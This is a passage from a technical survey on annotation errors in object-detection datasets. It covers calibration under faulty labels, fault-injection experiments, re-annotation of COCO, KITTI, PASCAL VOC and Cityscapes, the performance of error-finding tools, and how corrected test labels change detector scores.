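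Incomplete test labels can hide the underconfidence that incomplete training labels cause. Suppose that annotators missed a random quarter of the pedestrians in both the training and test data. The detector gives unmistakable pedestrians a score of 0.75, and 75% of these detections match a labelled box. All of the detections are correct, but the detector appears perfectly calibrated because its score matches the rate at which annotators labelled pedestrians.

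### Doubt in the scene and doubt from the labels

A detector may give a region a score of 0.6 for "person" because it shows a half-hidden shape that turns out to be a person six times out of ten, or because it shows an unmistakable person of a kind that annotators miss 40% of the time. In the first case, the score is correct, and only a better view or another sensor could improve on it. In the second, better labels would raise the score to 1. A team cannot tell from the score alone whether to spend money on sensors or on annotation.

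Cleaning the labels can also remove warranted doubt, leaving the detector more confident than the annotators were. Many projects make labels more consistent by asking several annotators and keeping the majority vote. Suppose each annotator independently calls a shape a pedestrian with probability 0.6. A detector trained on a single annotator's labels would learn to give such shapes a score of 0.6. Trained on majority votes, it would learn a score of 0.65 with three annotators and 0.75 with eleven.

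Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested confidence adjustment on small photographs and sentence pairs that many people had labelled. He adjusted each model once against the majority label and once against the full distribution of votes. The majority label gave worse results in all nine configurations, by 0.002 to 0.134 on the Brier score, which is the squared distance between stated and actual probabilities. The loss ranges from negligible to serious, depending on the task.

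Soft labels from re-annotation treat disagreement among annotators as information about the image, but sometimes it is just error, as when one of five annotators was not paying attention. There is also a correct answer to whether an object is a pedestrian, which a later video frame may reveal, and a vote among people looking at one frame only approximates the probability that a detector should output. Soft labels are still the most direct way to see where people disagree.

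Another option is to use disagreement between models. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) groups overlapping boxes from several detectors and lowers the confidence of any detection that only a few of them produce. However, if all the detectors learned from labels with the same systematic error, they would agree on it.

### Adjusting confidence with faulty labels

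Engineers commonly correct a model's calibration after training. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. Engineers choose T to fit a labelled validation set. With two classes, T = 2 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.81. A T below 1 makes the model more confident.

Temperature scaling with clean validation labels can undo much of the damage from symmetric errors in training. For w = 0.2, a temperature of 0.41 restores a score of 0.77 to 0.95. The correction is inexact, because the same temperature raises a score of 0.62 to 0.77 when it should be 0.70. Temperature scaling is unsuitable for missing annotations, because no temperature moves a score across 0.5. The pedestrian whose score fell from 0.6 to 0.45 because of missing labels stays below the threshold unless the team changes the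 threshold or divides the score by 1 − m.

Validation labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels, though. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, studied what happens then. If a classifier's true accuracy is A and a share w of the validation labels are wrong, spread evenly over K classes, its measured accuracy is about

(1 − w)A + w(1 − A)/(K − 1)

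One of Penso's classifiers sorted skin lesions into seven types with an accuracy of 91%. If 20% of the validation labels are wrong, the formula gives a measured accuracy of 73%. Temperature scaling treats the 18-point drop as over-confidence and raises the temperature T until the model's average confidence is about 73%. Penso's correction instead solves the formula for the true accuracy A in each confidence bin and fits T to the result. It requires the proportion of wrong labels but works without identifying them.

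He tested this on three kinds of medical image, using networks trained on clean labels and validation sets with a known share of wrong labels. The table gives the calibration error of one network type, in percent, calculated using bins with equal numbers of images.

| Images | No adjustment | Scaled on clean labels | Scaled on 20% wrong labels | Scaled with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 1.5 |
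| Skin lesions | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 2.2 | 13.0 | 2.4 |

In all three cases, scaling on faulty labels was worse than not scaling. The error for skin lesions was close to the 18 points the formula predicts.

Penso then put errors into the training labels as well and estimated their rate from the data. On a balanced set of chest X-rays with 20% wrong labels, accuracy fell only from 44.4% to 43.0%, but ordinary scaling left a calibration error of 10.5%. The correction reduced this to 6.4% with the estimated error rates and to 3.3% with the true ones. He concludes that calibration is much more sensitive to label errors than training is.

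The correction can make calibration worse when the estimated label error rate is inaccurate. In the full chest X-ray collection, more than 60% of the images show no disease, and the estimation method did not work well with this imbalance. With 5% of labels wrong, calibration error was 12.8% with the correction and 5.9% with ordinary scaling. Object detection data is far more unbalanced because almost every region is background. A team should probably measure its label error rate on a re-labelled sample before relying on such a correction.

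A related technique, conformal prediction, reports a set of possible answers or a range instead of a single confidence. For example, it might report that a pedestrian is between 18 and 22 metres away, with a guarantee that such ranges are right 90% of the time. Random errors in the labels used to set the range usually make it too wide. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) shows that a correction brings the width close to what clean labels would give, if the size of the errors is known. Underestimating the errors leaves the ranges safe but wider than necessary. Overestimating them makes the ranges too narrow, and the guarantee fails. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) offers a similar correction for classification, but assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class and not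 on the image. That assumption fails if annotators overlook distant pedestrians more often than near ones.

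## Experiments that add errors to training labels

The formulas predict whether a label error raises or lowers a detector's scores, but not how many more pedestrians the detector will miss. Researchers measure this by fault injection. They deliberately add errors to correct labels, train a detector on the altered labels and compare it with one trained on the originals.

### How fault injection works

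A careful experiment has six steps:

1. Take a dataset with the most accurate labels available and set part of it aside for testing.
2. Choose a type of error, such as a missing box, along with the share of labels to damage and a rule for picking them.
3. Apply the errors to a copy of the training labels, leaving the images and the test labels alone.
4. Train one detector on the original labels and another, with the same architecture and settings, on the damaged copy.
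5. Score both on the clean test set.
6. Repeat with new random seeds and compare the averages.

The labels are the only planned difference between the two detectors, so if the gap in their scores is clearly larger than the variation between runs, the injected errors caused it.

The sixth step takes a lot of computing time. Chan and colleagues ran each model 20 times, which took a month of computing. By the earlier formula, the standard error is about 0.3 times the standard deviation between runs with 20 runs in each group, compared with 1.4 times with one run in each. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) gives one figure per setting and no measure of variation, so differences of a few tenths of a point in its results may be due to chance.

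Experimenters also need to choose the error rate carefully. Chan and colleagues built a tool that injects five types of fault: a wrong class, a wrong class from an unrelated group, a misplaced and shrunken box, a missing box and a redundant box. They applied it to street photographs from COCO, scenes from a driving simulator and chest X-rays. They first put a single fault into 10% or 30% of the training images, which had no measurable effect. The street photographs contain 83,609 labelled objects in 11,544 images, so one fault in every tenth image damages only 1.4% of the labels. When they damaged 10% or 30% of all labels instead, every type of fault except redundant boxes had a significant effect. These results support the view that models tolerate occasional random mistakes, but show that this tolerance has a limit.

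### Results by type of error

The table below compares six experiments. Braun and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN to find pedestrians in street scenes from 31 European cities. They report miss rates, for which lower is better. *Weakly Supervised Dataset Collection for Robust Person Detection* (Minoguchi, Okayama and colleagues, 2020) also reports miss rates. For the other four experiments, higher scores are better. *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (Koksal, Ince and Alatan, 2020) reports the hit rate, the share of small drones found in thermal video, at 2.4 false alarms per minute. *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (Bernhard and Schubert, 2022) reports average precision (AP) on aerial and satellite images. *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage for Trauma Patients* (Sanner, Grauhan and colleagues, 2024) reports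 AP for finding bleeding in CT scans of the head. Chan and colleagues report mAP on street photographs.

| Injected error | Study | Labels affected | Score without injected errors (%) | Score with them (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing boxes, random | Braun and colleagues | 25% | 9.4 | 11.7 | 2.3 |
| Missing boxes, random | Koksal and colleagues | 25% | 97.5 | 97.2 | 0.3 |
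| Missing boxes, random | Bernhard and Schubert | 50% | 94.2 | 85.2 | 9.0 |
| Missing boxes, consecutive frames | Koksal and colleagues | 25% | 97.5 | 90.8 | 6.7 |
| Missing boxes, smaller bleeds | Sanner and colleagues | 10–20% of smaller bleeds | 51.4 | 45.3 | 6.1 |
| Extra boxes, random positions | Braun and colleagues | 50% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| Extra boxes, random positions | Bernhard and Schubert | 100% | 94.2 | 94.0 | 0.2 |
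| Extra boxes that resemble people | Braun and colleagues | 10% | 9.4 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| Boxes shifted by four pixels | Braun and colleagues | 50% | 9.4 | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| Box edges moved by up to 40% of the box's size | Bernhard and Schubert | 100% | 94.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| Boxes moved off the person | Minoguchi and colleagues | 30% | 23.86 | 24.81 | 0.95 |
| Wrong class | Chan and colleagues | 10% | 43 | 39 | 4 |

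The losses are not comparable across studies, because the scores, datasets and detectors differ. Comparisons within a study are more informative.

### Missing boxes

When Braun and colleagues deleted a quarter of the boxes, the miss rate rose by 2.3 points. They also trained the detector on 75% of the data with every box intact, and the miss rate was 10.0%. Having fewer examples therefore accounts for about 0.6 points of the increase, and the other 1.7 presumably arise because training treats unlabelled pedestrians as background.

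Their results for a second detector, R-FCN, support this explanation. They trained it with and without hard example mining, a method that concentrates training on the regions with the highest loss. Deleting a quarter of the boxes lowered performance by 3.0 points with mining and 1.7 without. A detector that already recognises pedestrians has a high loss on those whose boxes were deleted, so mining selects these mislabelled regions more often.

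Random deletion did even less harm in the drone study once the confidence threshold was lowered. With 25% of the boxes missing and the threshold still at 0.5, the hit rate fell from 97.5% to 94.1%, but false alarms also fell, from 2.4 per minute to 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 brought false alarms back to 2.4 per minute and the hit rate to 97.2%. The formula for missing annotations predicts a similar threshold, 0.375.

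People who label video, and the tracking software that helps them, tend to lose an object for many frames in a row. Koksal and colleagues imitated this by deleting the last 25 boxes in every 100 frames. The hit rate fell to 83.2%, and lowering the threshold raised it only to 90.8%. With 50 of every 100 frames affected, the hit rate with a lowered threshold was 56.0%.

They explain that a run of missing boxes removes whole poses of the drone from the labelled data. When random single frames lose their boxes, the neighbouring frames still show nearly the same view, and training on every second frame had not lowered the hit rate. The experiment therefore combines a label defect with a coverage defect. This makes the test more realistic, because real runs of missing boxes also combine the two, but it does not show how much damage each defect did.

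In the study of brain bleeds, deleting labels reduced average precision mainly on unfamiliar data. Sanner and colleagues deleted 20% of the training boxes around bleeds smaller than 1 cm³ and 10% of those around bleeds smaller than 10 cm³. On 30 test scans from the same collection as the training scans, average precision barely changed (from 72.8% to 73.2%), although recall fell from 87.7% to 83.1%. On 18 scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data, average precision fell from 51.4% to 45.3%. Shrinking, enlarging or moving the boxes by up to 10% caused a smaller drop. Small bleeds were more common in the hospital's scans, which may be why deleting their labels mattered more there. However, 18 scans is a small sample, and models from identical training runs can differ considerably on unfamiliar data.

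### Extra boxes

Extra boxes at random positions did little harm in most of these experiments. Bernhard and Schubert doubled the number of boxes in their training set, from 2,557 to 5,117, and their model's score fell by only 0.2 points. Braun and colleagues saw no change with 20% extra boxes. These results fit the earlier calculation for stray boxes on patches of road.

Braun and colleagues then put extra boxes where a mistake was plausible. They ran a partly trained detector on the training images, took its 11,000 most confident false positives and labelled them all as pedestrians. This increased the number of labelled pedestrians by only 10% but raised the miss rate to 12.7%, the highest for any label error they tested with Faster R-CNN. Per box, these labels did roughly 30 times as much damage as random ones. The formulas predict this difference because the false labels are concentrated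 on things that look like people. Some of the boxes may also have been loose fits around real pedestrians, which would have taught the detector to place boxes badly as well.

Two results do not fit this pattern. Koksal and colleagues reprint figures from an experiment by Chadwick and Newman on KITTI, an early driving dataset. Average precision fell from 0.629 to 0.560 with 25% extra boxes, and to 0.587 with 50%. The extra boxes did some harm, but part of the drop is probably variation between training runs, since twice as many errors did less damage.

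The other exception comes from the drone study itself. Koksal and colleagues compared extra boxes placed at random with boxes that followed one patch of background through consecutive frames. They expected the recurring boxes to do more harm, but the hit rate was 95.6% with the recurring boxes and 94.1% with the random ones. They concluded that their method had not produced errors from which the detector could generalise. A recurring error may therefore do little harm unless it also looks like something the detector is meant to find.

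### Misplaced boxes

Detectors tolerate slightly misplaced boxes, but their performance drops quickly as the errors get larger or more common. When Braun and colleagues shifted boxes by four pixels both vertically and horizontally, the miss rate was 9.8% with a fifth of the boxes shifted and 12.3% with half. Bernhard and Schubert moved the edges of every box by random amounts. Movements of up to 20% of the box's width or height lowered detection scores by 1.9 points on aerial images and 4.2 on PASCAL VOC, and movements of up to 40% lowered them by 22 points on both.

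A shift of a given size reduces IoU most for small objects. If an annotator places a 40-by-100-pixel box four pixels too far right and four too low, its IoU with the correct box is 0.76. The same mistake on a distant pedestrian's 20-by-50-pixel box gives an IoU of 0.58, barely above the usual matching threshold of 0.5.

Minoguchi and colleagues trained a detector first on a million boxes, some of them deliberately misplaced, and then on the Caltech pedestrian data without injected errors. They moved the misplaced boxes completely off the people they belonged to, so each move created both a missing annotation and a spurious box. Moving 30% of the boxes raised the miss rate by less than a percentage point. This small increase may not show that the detector tolerates such errors, because the second stage of training could repair much of the damage, as in the medical experiments by Jaus and colleagues.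 The miss rate was also higher with 40% of the boxes moved (26.8%) than with 50% (25.5%), so a difference of about a point may be chance. With every box moved, the miss rate reached 38.6%, compared with 33.9% for a detector that had learned only general image classification before the Caltech data.

### Wrong classes and severity

In the street photographs, giving a wrong class to 10% of the objects lowered mAP only from 0.43 to 0.39. Chan and colleagues argue that mAP hides part of the damage, because confusing a bus with a truck costs as much as confusing a person with a train. They propose a metric called Object Precision Delta, which differs from mAP in two ways. It leaves out objects that a model trained without injected faults also gets wrong, and it weights false positives by severity:

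precision = TP/(TP + w × FP)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The weight w is 0.5 if the two confused classes belong to the same group, such as vehicles, and 2 if they belong to different groups.

Suppose an image contains two cars and a detector reports "car" three times, with the first and third predictions correct. Ordinary average precision is 0.83. If the second prediction is of a bus, the weighted version is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/2.5 = 0.9. If it is of a person, the result is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/4 = 0.75.

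For the detector whose mAP fell 9%, from 0.43 to 0.39, the severity-weighted score fell 31%, from 0.49 to 0.34. Misplaced boxes had a similar effect on another detector, lowering its mAP from 0.44 to 0.43 and its weighted score from 0.59 to 0.51. Chan and colleagues found that box errors made small objects, such as people and stop signs, more likely to end up in the wrong group.

The size of these drops depends on the weights, which Chan and colleagues chose after trying many combinations. The injected errors may also make wrong class labels look more dangerous than they usually are, because a random replacement can turn a bus into a stop sign, whereas a human annotator is more likely to call it a truck. Annotators' real mistakes would then lower this metric less, although a detector should learn them more easily because they recur.

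### Several errors at once

Real datasets usually contain several types of error, and their combined effect can exceed the sum of their separate effects. In the aerial images, deleting half of the boxes lowered performance by 9.0 points and moving their edges by up to 40% lowered it by 22.2, while doing both lowered it by 43.9. In the drone study, runs of missing boxes, random extra boxes and shifted boxes lowered performance by 6.7, 3.4 and 9.7 points separately, a total of 19.8, but by 24.7 points when combined. Experiments with a single type of error may therefore underestimate the harm from a dataset with several.

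Better training methods can undo much of the harm from label errors. Bernhard and Schubert used a slowly updated copy of the detector to correct boxes and fill in missing ones during training. When box edges in PASCAL VOC were off by up to 40%, this raised average precision from 58.8% to 77.3%. Ordinary training on the original labels reached 80.8%. Chan and colleagues combined three detectors by voting, which improved the severity-weighted score by an average of 34% over single detectors.

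### Newer studies of lidar and segmentation models

Most of the detectors in these experiments have designs from 2015 to 2019. Changing the design within that period made little difference to how much label errors reduced accuracy. Bernhard and Schubert trained Faster R-CNN and two one-stage detectors, one of them anchor-free, on PASCAL VOC with misplaced boxes and only one box left per image. All three scored 80% to 81% with the original labels and 40% to 45% with the damaged ones. Transformer-based detectors give unlabelled regions less weight in training, so missing boxes could affect them differently.

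Injection studies from 2025 and 2026 cover models that assign a class to every pixel, lidar point or small cube of space instead of drawing boxes. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline parts of the heart in 500 ultrasound images. When the added errors affected the parts at random, outline quality declined only gradually as the error rate rose. It declined much more when the errors were systematic, for example if every damaged label had shrunken outlines or showed heart muscle as part of the chamber. One systematic error, leaving part of the left chamber unlabelled, did little harm. These results largely match the older finding that recurring errors do more damage than random ones. Islam and colleagues regard their highest error rates as a worst case, since annotation errors typically affect less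 than 10% of the data.

*Can we Trust Unreliable Voxels?* (2026) examines models that divide a vehicle's surroundings into small cubes, called voxels, and predict what occupies each one. A model trained with 50% of the occupied voxels relabelled at random still predicted well which voxels were occupied, but it was much worse at identifying what occupied them than a model trained with 20% relabelled. This is partly to be expected, because most of the random changes replaced one kind of object with another and so still labelled the voxel as occupied.

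In *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels*, Kong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave random wrong classes to a fixed share of the points in lidar training scans. The mean IoU of their baseline model dropped significantly as they raised this share to a maximum of 50%. According to the formulas, though, even 50% should leave the model's decisions almost unchanged, because the right class is still the most common label.

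The loss function may explain the discrepancy, because Kong and colleagues give rare classes extra weight. Suppose there are 11 classes and 10% of the labels on road points are wrong, spread evenly over the other ten classes. If the loss counts a "cyclist" label 100 times as heavily as a "road" label, the 1% of road points labeled "cyclist" outweigh the 90% labeled "road", and the model classifies road as cyclist. The damage therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the labels. Kong and colleagues' own method, which filters predictions by confidence, beat the best method they had adapted from image classification by an average of 4.6 points with 10% wrong labels and 8.6 points with 50%.

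### The strengths and limits of injection

Injecting errors is the most direct way to show that a label error can change a model, because the experimenter controls the error and knows the original label. It gives stronger evidence of harm than of safety. If person-like boxes damage a detector in an experiment, similar boxes in a real dataset probably damage it too. But if randomly scattered boxes do no damage, that is little evidence that annotators' real mistakes are harmless.

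The "clean" labels in these experiments already contain errors. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found faults in 37% of COCO's annotations. In the drone dataset, reviewers preferred automatically corrected labels for 66 of the 100 videos, and training on the corrected set raised the hit rate from 97.5% to 98.0% even with uncorrected test labels. The million boxes in the experiment by Minoguchi and colleagues came from a detector, and 7% of a 1,000-box sample from the full collection contained no person. The pedestrian labels from Braun and colleagues are better, with an estimated 0.7% of pedestrians missing in the test set.

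An experiment that adds errors to existing labels measures the effect of the additional errors, not the difference between flawed and perfect labels. If a dataset already lacks 10% of its bounding boxes and a researcher deletes a quarter of the rest, 32.5% are missing, and the experiment measures only the harm of going from 10% to 32.5%. If the original training and test labels share a systematic error, the detector trained on the original labels and the one trained on the altered labels both learn it, and neither gets a lower test score for it.

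Injected errors may also differ from real ones. *Staged Voxel-Level Deep Reinforcement Learning for 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) considers random class changes unrealistic for organ outlines, and instead enlarges or shrinks the outlines or uses another model's mistakes. *From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure* (2025) argues that enlarging and shrinking are also too uniform, since real mistakes vary irregularly along the boundary. The same problem affects research on error-finding tools, and *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) acknowledges that its simulated errors probably do not cover the full range of real ones. In the satellite-image experiments by Saif and colleagues, real errors usually did more damage than simulated errors chosen to match them, which suggests that the difference matters.

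Researchers can make injected errors more realistic by measuring real ones first. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how far boxes around moving objects are from their correct positions and adds errors of that size to the labels of Argoverse 2, a driving dataset. The added errors lowered a detector's scores by more than the margin that had once put it first on the benchmark. Because the errors went into the validation labels, the experiment shows how they distort a score but not what a model learns from them. The errors were also drawn at random, so they match the real errors in size but not necessarily in pattern.

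Average scores can also hide the damage from systematic errors. The experiments described here did not test the earlier prediction that deleting all construction workers' boxes would harm them more than deleting the same number of boxes at random. Suppose that construction workers make up 2% of the pedestrians in a test set, and that deleting their training boxes raises the detector's miss rate for them from 10% to 100%. If nothing else changes, the overall miss rate rises by only 1.8 points, less than the 2.3 points that Braun and colleagues measured after deleting a quarter of all boxes at random. A team would have to score construction workers separately to notice that the detector misses all of them.

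## Studies that find and correct real label errors

Re-annotation avoids the question of whether injected errors are realistic. A team relabels an existing dataset more carefully and compares the new labels with the old ones to count and classify the real errors. If the team also trains a detector on each set of labels, it can measure how much the errors changed what the detector learned.

### How common real errors are

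Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated COCO, PASCAL VOC and the driving datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. They split the work into small tasks, which took paid annotators 5,000 hours in total. Three people in turn put a dot on every object of one class in an image, including doubtful ones, and each could see and add to the earlier dots. One annotator then drew a tight box around each dotted object, and another checked it. Finally, at least 11 people chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve". Their votes became a soft label, so a vehicle that nine people called a car and two called a van was labelled 0.82 car and 0.18 van.

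The error rates below are percentages of the number of original boxes. A box is missing if no original box overlaps the object with an IoU above 0.1, and misplaced if the best overlap is between 0.1 and 0.5. The strict counts include only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class had a probability of at least 0.8.

| Dataset | Original boxes | New boxes | Missing | Misplaced | Missing (strict) | Misplaced (strict) |
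|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 (+60%) | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| COCO (validation images) | 36,781 | 51,487 (+40%) | 44.1% | 21.0% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 (+9%) | 11.6% | 7.0% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 (+5%) | 8.4% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Wrong classes were much rarer, at 0.1% to 2.6% even under the broad definition. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main kind of label error in all four datasets, which is true when every object is counted. Among large, clear objects, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes, although some of the boxes counted as misplaced are really unlabelled objects that overlap a labelled neighbour. The strict percentages are also too low, because they count errors only on large objects but divide by the number of original boxes of every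 size.

KITTI's 57.4% is also misleading because it includes objects that the new annotators labelled in "don't care" regions, which the original annotators had marked because they contained unlabelled objects. Outside these regions, the number of missing boxes falls from 22,710 to 6,650 (17% of the original boxes), or to 397 (1%) under the strict definition. If a training procedure skips the marked regions, the detector is not trained to treat the unlabelled cars there as background, so about 70% of KITTI's missing boxes may have done no harm.

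COCO has a similar complication because its original annotators could draw one "crowd" box around a group, while the new annotators boxed each member. The number of labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039, and the number of books nearly tripled. Experts who reviewed 600 COCO images judged that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects. At that rate, complete labelling would add about 15% more boxes, not 40%. The experts probably counted objects inside a crowd box as labelled.

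These counts depend on what the labels were supposed to include. The team found no published labelling rules for COCO or KITTI, so it inferred them from the existing labels. Some of the "errors" may therefore reflect differences between the original annotators' rules and the inferred ones.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, re-annotated the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. The number of pedestrians without a box ranged from 42 to 683, depending on how the study defined a missing label, which involved the minimum size, the required agreement among annotators and the treatment of "don't care" regions. Under a fairly strict definition, 97 pedestrians had no box and 109 had a badly fitting one, which is the basis for the study's headline figure of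 at least 18% missing or inaccurate labels. Even the lowest count is troubling for a driving dataset, because those 42 people were at least 40 pixels tall, stood outside the "don't care" regions and were recognisable to nearly everyone who was asked.

Re-annotation also introduces errors. Expert reviewers found that the new labels still missed from 3.8% of visible objects in Cityscapes to 11.6% in KITTI. The COCO re-annotators also left out 3,057 boxes that were in the original labels, and a review found two-thirds of them valid. Wrong classes were no less common than before. In the study of KITTI pedestrians, the quickest way of checking boxes, asking "Is the object a pedestrian?", introduced more errors than it removed. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing gave better results but took more time.

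### 3D boxes that ignore motion

Some label errors arise because driving datasets usually give all the boxes in a lidar scan a single timestamp, though a rotating lidar typically takes 0.1 seconds to complete the scan. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) moves 3 metres in that time. An annotator who fits a box to the laser points places the car where it was when the laser hit it. If that happened 0.03 seconds after the timestamp, the box is 0.9 metres too far ahead.

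*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* describes a method for correcting the 3D boxes that mark objects in laser scans. The method estimates each object's speed, acceleration and rate of turning from several scans, shifts the laser points to where they would have been at the scan's timestamp, and moves the box to fit them. The researchers applied it to ten recordings from each of three datasets: Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private one. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the corrected positions. Most of the error was along the direction of travel, and it grew with speed. Boxes tended to be too far ahead in Argoverse 2 and too far behind in the other two datasets, because the datasets place the timestamp at different points in the scan. Errors were as large for nearby vehicles as for distant ones.

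The researchers had no independent measurement of the vehicles' true positions. The corrected boxes contain 18% to 30% more of the shifted laser points than the originals, but the method positions the boxes partly to maximise that number. The Argoverse 2 recordings were the ones with the fastest traffic, so the typical error is probably smaller. The pattern is still convincing because the errors vary with direction and speed as the explanation predicts.

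Because this error is systematic, a detector that can infer speed could learn to report fast cars slightly ahead of their true position, and it would score better for doing so if the test labels had the same error. Nobody has measured this effect for the three datasets. The method was too slow to correct a whole dataset, so the researchers left retraining to future work.

### Why error-finding tools miss so much

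Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, so researchers have built tools that direct reviewers to the most likely errors. Most of these tools run a detector on the labelled images and look for disagreements between its predictions and the labels. Loss inspection flags objects where the detector's loss is high. ObjectLab scores the label quality of each image as a whole. MetaDetect uses a second model to estimate whether each detection is correct, then flags detections that are probably correct but match no label.

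Penquitt and colleagues tested all three tools on the real errors they had found. They compared the tools with a simple alternative that sorts all detections matching no label by the detector's confidence. Each cell in the table gives precision (the share of flagged cases that were real errors) followed by recall (the share of real errors that were flagged), both measured at the cut-off that best balances the two.

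| Method | KITTI | COCO | PASCAL VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by confidence | 57% / 62% | 38% / 51% | 37% / 54% | 28% / 44% |
| ObjectLab | 41% / 34% | 35% / 28% | 29% / 23% | 24% / 39% |
| MetaDetect | 51% / 16% | 30% / 33% | 43% / 31% | 24% / 34% |
| Loss inspection | 21% / 25% | 14% / 31% | 7% / 14% | 19% / 41% |

The simple method gave the best balance on every dataset, but it still missed between 38% and 56% of the errors. Based on its figures for COCO, reviewers would check roughly 32,600 cases to find 12,400 of the 24,200 errors. Checking every unmatched detection would find 98% of the errors, but reviewers would have to check more than a million cases.

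The ranking of the tools is less certain than it appears in the table. Loss inspection works only with certain detector designs, so it was tested with a weaker detector than the other methods. When all the methods used that weaker detector, ObjectLab did best on COCO. MetaDetect did best on three of the four datasets when only large, clear errors counted.

Developers have mostly tested such tools on injected errors, which are easier to find than real ones. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, for example, describes a tool trained on labels that its developers had deleted, invented or assigned to a wrong class, each with equal probability. In Cityscapes, they altered labels only for objects that covered at least 800 pixels. A car whose label is deleted at random is usually an ordinary car, so the detector recognises it with high confidence and the missing label is easy to spot.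 Human annotators tend to miss objects that are small, half hidden or tightly packed, which are also difficult for detectors. A detector trained on the same dataset may also have learned to ignore the kinds of object that the annotators missed.

Wrong classes made up about a third of the injected errors, but only 1% to 3% of the real ones in the four re-annotated datasets. A reviewer can find a wrong class by checking the existing boxes, but has to search the whole image to find a missing box.

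Until recently, label-checking tools missed many errors because the detector never proposed a box for them. In the KITTI pedestrian study, re-annotation found 330 people at least 25 pixels tall with a missing or badly fitting box. One detector proposed boxes for 186 of them and another for 260, so no method of sorting the proposals could have found the rest. When smaller people were also counted, up to 66% of the errors went unnoticed. The tools still found 150 to 200 errors for no more than the cost of the cheapest fully manual method.

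Newer detectors have largely removed this limit. The 2026 benchmark used Grounding DINO, a large model that accepts class names as text, and included even its least confident detections. These overlapped at least slightly with 98% to 100% of the errors. The remaining difficulty is separating the real errors from far more false alarms. The benchmark did not include a test of the same tools on injected errors in the same images, so it does not show how much of their poor performance comes from the switch to real errors.

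### What corrected test labels do to scores

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against the original and the new test labels to measure how much label errors distort scores. The table shows the mAP of four of them, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The new test labels include only objects whose class had a probability of at least 0.8.

| Detector | COCO, original → new | Cityscapes, original → new | KITTI, original → new |
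|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 → 52.1 | 34.2 → 43.8 | 29.2 → 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 → 47.2 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 78.5 → 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 → 47.8 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 74.7 → 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 → 43.1 | 35.9 → 41.0 | 65.3 → 26.7 |

Scores fell on COCO, mainly because the new labels included many small objects that the detectors missed. Scores rose on Cityscapes, where the new labels matched some detections previously counted as false positives and left out some doubtful objects.

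The paper describes the rankings as largely stable. On COCO and PASCAL VOC, only detectors with neighbouring ranks changed places. But Grounding DINO moved from fourth to first on KITTI, and from fourth to second on Cityscapes. Grounding DINO had not been trained on either dataset's labels, unlike the three detectors that had ranked above it. A team choosing a detector for a car could therefore choose differently depending on which labels it used.

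RT-DETR-L seems to have learned to overlook unlabelled objects, but this can explain only part of its drop of about 50 points on KITTI. Its score on large objects, few of which had lacked a box, also fell from 80.2 to 44.4, while Grounding DINO's rose from 36.2 to 67.5. The two sets of labels probably also differ in where the edges of a box go, or in which vehicles count as vans. If so, much of the change reflects a different labelling convention, and RT-DETR-L's detections may be at least as useful to a driver as its original score suggested.

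Penquitt and colleagues use the soft labels to compare a detector's confidence with the annotators' votes. They measure the gap as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the votes are 0.82 for "car" and 0.18 for "van", while the detector gives 0.55 to "car", 0.20 to "van" and 0.25 to "background". The gap is then (0.27 + 0.02 + 0.25)/2 = 0.27. For detections that matched a labelled object in COCO, the average gap ranged from 0.25 to 0.75, depending on the detector. A related measure gave 0.26 to 0.63 between detectors and annotators, and about 0.1 between two groups of annotators.

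The researchers conclude that detectors are poorly aligned with human perception. Their result shows that detectors are much less certain than people about objects that are really there, which is not the same as being poorly calibrated. Suppose a detector reports 100 objects with a confidence of 0.7, and 70 of them are real, so it is perfectly calibrated. If all the annotators agree about those 70 objects, each one has a gap of 0.3 between the detector's confidence and the annotators' agreement. The comparison leaves out the 30 false detections, for which 0.7 was too high, so even a perfectly calibrated detector looks too cautious. The researchers had calibrated the confidence figures against the original labels before making the comparison.

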